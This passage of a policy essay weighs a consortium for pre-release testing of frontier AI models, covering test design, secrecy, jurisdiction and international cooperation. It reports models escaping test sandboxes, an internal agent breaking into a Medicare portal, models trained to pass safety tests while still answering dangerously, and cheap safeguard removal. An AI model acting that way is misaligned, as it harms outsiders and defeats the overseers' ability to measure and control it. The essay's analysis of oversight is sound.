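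Even evaluators without such ties depend on being invited back. METR and Redwood said that when they drafted their report on the Hugging Face attack, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents, though they stood by their findings. Compulsory access would remove much of this pressure, because a developer could not refuse the next visit.

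The companies discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would make a shared tester harder to run. A consortium could comply by giving each developer its own team and having all the teams use the same test manual. There is some precedent for one organisation working inside several rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to non-public information.

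### One test from start to finish

Suppose a consortium wants to know whether a new model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Biologists employed by the consortium write the test questions, and a second team checks them for errors. No one on either team is on loan from a member. Members see the topics and a few harmless sample questions so they can make sure their models work with the testing software.

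Thirty days before release, the developer submits the final model both with and without its filters. It loads the encrypted weights into an enclave in a data centre that the supervising agency controls, because if the test ran on the developer's own computers, its staff might read the questions in the logs.

The testers first run 200 questions with the filters off. The model gives dangerously useful answers to 150 of them, or 75%, so a stolen copy would be a serious threat and the agency may require stronger protection for the weights. With the filters on, 6 dangerous answers get through, or 3%, which looks acceptable if the agency's limit is 5%. But with only 200 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 6.4%.

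The testers ask another 600 questions. If 24 dangerous answers get through across all 800 questions, the rate is still 3%, but the plausible range narrows to about 2.0% to 4.4%. The model passes this part of the test. The testers then spend a week trying to get around the filters by other means.

| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The developer | Its scores, a description of each fault and a short period to reply or make repairs |
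| The supervising agency | All results and, on a secure system, the full answers |
| Other members | A warning about any fault their models may share, without the developer's name, scores or launch date |
| The public | Whether the model passed, what the testers looked for and what they could not check |

The warning to other members works like the combined figures that trustees prepare for chemical companies under REACH. Publishing whether each model passed would go further than INPO does, since INPO keeps its plant scores confidential. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix faults before assessors publish them. This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use, provided the agency sets the deadline and hears about the flaw at once.

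### Keeping the questions secret

A list of good questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers, could itself help someone make one. WMDP, a public test from 2024, reduces this risk by covering related knowledge and leaving out the most sensitive items. This makes it safer to share but a less direct measure of the danger. A consortium could publish a test of that kind and restrict a more realistic one to a small group with security clearance.

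However, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. A developer that fails should be able to send an expert to read the disputed questions in a guarded room, without taking any notes out. The consortium would then retire those questions.

Developers could also spoil a test by training on it. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI, which created the test, said in January 2025 that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch was also preparing a set of problems that OpenAI could not see. Outsiders had to trust that OpenAI kept its promise, though none of this proves that it didn't.

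Training a model on a safety test can be more misleading than training it on a mathematics test. A developer could raise its model's score by teaching it to refuse the exact questions in the test, while the model still gave dangerous answers to similar ones.

The consortium can look for this by mixing in new questions. Suppose a model refuses 95% of 200 old questions but only 80% of 200 new ones. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 6 points, so a 15-point gap needs another explanation. The wording of the new questions may make them harder for models to recognise as dangerous, but that becomes much less likely if every other member's model refuses the two sets equally often. An auditor with access to only one model could not make this comparison.

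### When the tester is at fault

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In Anthropic's case, test environments that should have been sealed were connected to the open internet. If a consortium ran every member's model in one shared environment, a single mistake could let several companies' models attack outsiders before anyone noticed. The consortium would then have to stop testing all of them while it fixed the environment.

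A break-in at the consortium could also expose secrets from several developers at once. Giving each member a separate test environment would limit the damage, and a second test team with its own equipment could keep working if the first had to stop. Before using a new environment, the testers should try to break out of it, using a harmless program in place of the model.

The consortium would also need its own complete records. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit. If the consortium itself might be to blame, the supervising agency should hold a copy of the logs from the start.

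## Foreign developers and openly released models

Even a well-run consortium can test only the models it has access to. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, both open and closed, outside British jurisdiction. The United States is home to many of these companies but has the same problem with Chinese ones.

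### What gives a government a hold on a developer

A government needs some connection to a company before it can order the company to join anything.

| Connection | Whom it reaches | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Companies registered in the country | Register abroad |
| Sale in the market | Anyone who sells there, wherever they are based | Withhold the model from that country |
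| Public procurement | Suppliers to the government | Sell only to private customers |
| Cloud computing | Developers that rent computers from firms under the country's control | Rent elsewhere or build a data centre |
| Chips | Developers that need chips the country controls | Use weaker chips or get them through third countries |

Incorporation is the simplest legal basis for requiring a company to join, and in the United States it would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. A company can reincorporate abroad more easily than it can move its researchers, so the law should also cover firms that do most of their work in the country.

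Hassabis's plan would reach foreign companies through a rule tied to sales, which covers them too. The rule's strength depends on how much those companies want the customers. In 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable, Meta released the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 model under a licence that gave no rights to people and companies based in the European Union. Australia, with about 28 million people, has less bargaining power than the EU, with about 450 million.

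Procurement requirements work well for influencing companies that want government contracts. American agencies already use a common security review, FedRAMP, for the cloud services they buy. Such requirements would have little influence on a foreign laboratory that gives its models away.

A government can regulate chips and cloud computing before a model exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites research that describes computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", since it is a physical resource with few suppliers. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, California's SB 1047 would have placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making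 American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those that train large models.

However, Washington mainly uses its control over chips to hold Chinese developers back. On 16 November 2026 it announced that shipping advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require a licence, to stop Chinese firms from using them in data centres there. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, adds that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. If a government refuses to sell a laboratory any chips, it cannot offer them in return for accepting tests.

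### The European Union's duties

The EU AI Act applies to companies that place a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. A free release can count if it is part of a business. Before placing a model on that market, a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative gives officials a local contact, as an "only representative" does under European chemicals law. It checks that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

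The act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current American state law.

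These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a laboratory with a turnover of €100 million. The Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, so the threat of keeping its model off the market could be more effective.

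The EU's AI Act does not require developers to join an association or test together, and it does not generally require outside evaluation. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the act still binds it. The EU could likewise accept membership of a testing consortium as one way to meet a duty that applies to every developer. That would also weaken the objection that succeeded in *Sigurjónsson*, since no company would have to join.

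### Australia's plan for every company that operates there

Australia's November 2026 plan would go further than the EU by making outside evaluation compulsory for every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. They would also have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

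The government expects to introduce its AI standards bill in early 2027, as Information Age reported in *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* when ministers first announced the bill. Piper Alderman notes that ministers have yet to set the penalties or a starting date.

A duty tied only to sales would be too narrow, because the breach that prompted the plan involved an internal OpenAI agent that no customer was using. On 19 June the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending.

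OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but told the Australian authorities only on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later.

The Australian plan would bind the company as well as its products, so it could cover OpenAI's internal agents. But it might not cover a foreign laboratory with no Australian business whose agent did the same thing. The review of the breach suggested a new crime that could help here, a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that create a model and don't take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Prosecutors could argue that the offence occurred where the damage was done, though they would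 probably need help from the company's home country to enforce a penalty.

A parliamentary committee also wanted to use Australia's data centres as leverage over developers. It recommended giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Developers could avoid this condition by training elsewhere, and Australia wants the investment. OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre near Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

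According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee's final report suggests that laboratories training abroad could meet the duties through the international network of AI safety institutes. Developers would not have to repeat the same evaluation in every country, but this would work only if the network could test unreleased models.

### Models that nobody sells

If a company that publishes its model weights has customers and offices in the country, the government can treat it like any other developer until release. After that, even a recall order from the Commission cannot retrieve the copies. If the publisher is anonymous, or is a foreign start-up that sells nothing in the country, the government may have no one to enrol in a consortium.

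Testing therefore has to happen before release, and testers need to judge an open-weight model with its safeguards off. The invented model in the previous section passed with its filters on but gave dangerous answers to 75% of questions without them. If its developer planned to publish the weights, testers should judge it by its results without filters. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak safeguards for irreversible releases among ten gaps in British policy.

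The law can also apply to companies that distribute the model. A website can remove the files, and a cloud company can refuse to run the model for paying customers. A consortium could advise these companies without the developer's permission, because it could download the weights and test the model itself.

CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model in the study complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Businesses can use results like these to avoid a model, but this kind of test comes too late to stop criminals from keeping a copy.

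People who alter a published model are harder to regulate. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Gade and his colleagues removed Llama's safeguards for less than $200, so the kind of change that worries regulators most would fall far below the threshold.

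Strict rules on publication would also have a drawback. The same Australian committee that wants tighter duties on frontier developers also wants to support businesses that adapt open-weight models. It heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions, even in friendly countries, can affect Australia's access to foreign AI. A business with its own copy of the weights can keep using the model without a foreign supplier's permission.

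### How much time a members-only rule would buy

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Both estimates predate models released in 2026 and mainly describe general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

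Suppose a consortium discovers in January that a member's new closed model can plan serious cyberattacks, and the developer releases it with strong filters. By these estimates, a comparable open-weight model from outside the consortium would appear between April and September, giving software companies three to eight months to repair the flaws such models can find.

Delaying the closed model's release might not add any time before outside developers catch up. If they depend on their own research, they will catch up on the same date with or without the delay. But if they train their models on the closed model's answers, they cannot start until it is released, so a delay would hold them back as well.

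Three months is enough to patch a lot of widely used software if someone finds the flaws quickly, but it is very little time to develop and manufacture a vaccine. A rule that covers only consortium members would therefore help more against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. Governments would have more reason to extend the rule to every publisher they can reach when the threat is biological.

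### Whether binding domestic firms helps China

President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). People who share his concern can argue that each week an American model spends in testing gives customers more time to choose a rival. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and easy to adopt, and a business that has built its products on one may not switch back. American rules would then have less influence over the models that much of the world uses. Chinese spies could also target the consortium.

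The size of the American lead over China is a reason to doubt that testing would erase it. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. A 30-day test would use up about a seventh of that lead if all research stopped in the meantime, but a developer can work on its next model while testers examine the finished one. If the testing requirement applied to every model sold in the United States, Chinese services there would face the same test. China has also regulated its own developers since 2023, when it began requiring security assessments for chatbots that could influence public opinion, although its aim is largely to control what the chatbots say.

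A thief who copied an American model's weights could erase the American lead overnight. A consortium that made its members guard their weights better might therefore preserve more of that lead than a month's delay for testing would lose.

The fear of falling behind is much more justified when the proposal is a joint slowdown. If American companies stopped improving their models for seven months and Chinese companies did not, the average American lead could disappear.

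### Three international designs

Countries could keep separate national consortia and accept each other's test results. A model that passed in the United States would then have to take only any extra tests that British law required before release in Britain. The main danger is that one country could attract developers by offering easy tests, because the others would have agreed to accept the results. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international body would certify countries whose rules met a common standard, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones.

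Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, instead proposed a single body of developers and outside evaluators. It would coordinate their tests, produce standards and help organise a joint response when a test revealed a danger. They argue that the present arrangement is too complicated because developers, evaluators and regulators have to deal with each other separately. Twelve developers, 10 evaluators and 10 regulators would have 340 such relationships (12 × 10 + 12 × 10 + 10 × 10). If each dealt only with the consortium, there would be 32.

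The consortium could also help testers cover a wider range of risks. In September 2023 Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six known outside evaluators of large-scale risks and observed that those working with the leading laboratories seemed to concentrate on extreme dangers and neglect others, such as harm to economies or political systems. Bringing developers and evaluators together would make it easier to assign neglected work. But without national laws behind it, the consortium would depend on its members' consent, as WANO does in nuclear power.

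The most ambitious design, proposed by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), would replace competing developers of advanced AI with one highly secure institution supported by its member states. Those states would ban advanced AI development everywhere else, but companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. According to Scholefield and colleagues, a related proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil would have MAGIC take over the development of models trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so companies would have to stop building every model above the EU threshold.

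MAGIC would remove the race between companies and the problem of testing a rival's model without learning its secrets. It would also put the most powerful models in one institution, where a mistake or a theft could affect every member state. Nobody outside could build a comparable model to check its work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis do not try to explain how governments would reach agreement on the ban.

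Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that leaves development with existing laboratories. Above a computing threshold, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, security and management, and it could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. This is more plausible than MAGIC because the institutes already exist. The largest obstacle is giving them authority over companies in other countries, since a British order to pause an American training run would need American support.

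### What national institutes have tested together

Ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not join. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint testing exercise that month on Meta's Llama 3.1.

A larger group then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. A consortium with testers from several countries has an advantage in finding these weaknesses, because an English-speaking team may not recognise a harmful answer in Telugu.

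In July 2025 a third exercise tested AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Its main purpose was to improve testing methods, not to decide whether particular models were safe. That December the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The first two exercises used models with published weights, so no developer had to trust ten governments with confidential information. The American and British institutes jointly examined OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024, but the two countries are close allies and the companies had agreed to the testing. Under the Australian committee's plan, the network would have to do more than this.

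### Where the US–China dialogue stands

According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Before the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. The two sides had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

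The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November produced no major breakthrough, but according to the Chinese account it did produce a promise of greater cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government appears to have announced a joint test.

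Trump also rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI at the summit, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. That rules out American support for a body like MAGIC for now, but not an exchange of testing methods, which requires neither country to give up control.

Britain hopes to achieve more with a wider group. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, including independent assessment of developers, at the G20 summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the AI Security Institute will publish proposed technical standards for discussion. The National describes the aim as a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Without the United States and China, such a coalition could still set conditions for entry to its members'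 markets, but it would contain few frontier developers and would need American cooperation to inspect most closed models.

### Export controls and secret tests

That cooperation can end suddenly. According to CSIS, the export-control order of 12 June 2026 that froze Anthropic's models barred non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable. Under those terms, a British or Australian official could not have tested them. If Australia had already required its own institute to evaluate both models, Anthropic could not have obeyed both governments while still operating in Australia. The German potash producers faced a similar conflict between German and American law.

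American export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A consortium might therefore need licences for its own foreign staff before they could inspect a member's weights. Congress could reduce the problem by creating a standing licence for named institutes in allied countries. If the US government did not allow direct access, American testers could run a foreign institute's test questions on the model and return only the scores.

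Some test questions would also be secret. A realistic test for nuclear or biological weapons risks may draw on classified knowledge that a government won't share even with an ally. Another country would then have to accept the result without seeing the questions.

The institutes could use open-weight models to check each other's secret tests. For example, the American and British teams could each run their own test on the same three models. If the American test found dangerous answers 10%, 40% and 70% of the time, and the British test found them 12%, 38% and 73%, each team would have some reason to trust the other's verdict on a closed model. British results of 2%, 5% and 9% would suggest that the British test was easier to pass or measured something different. The teams could then compare their methods on harmless questions before either country relied on the other's results.
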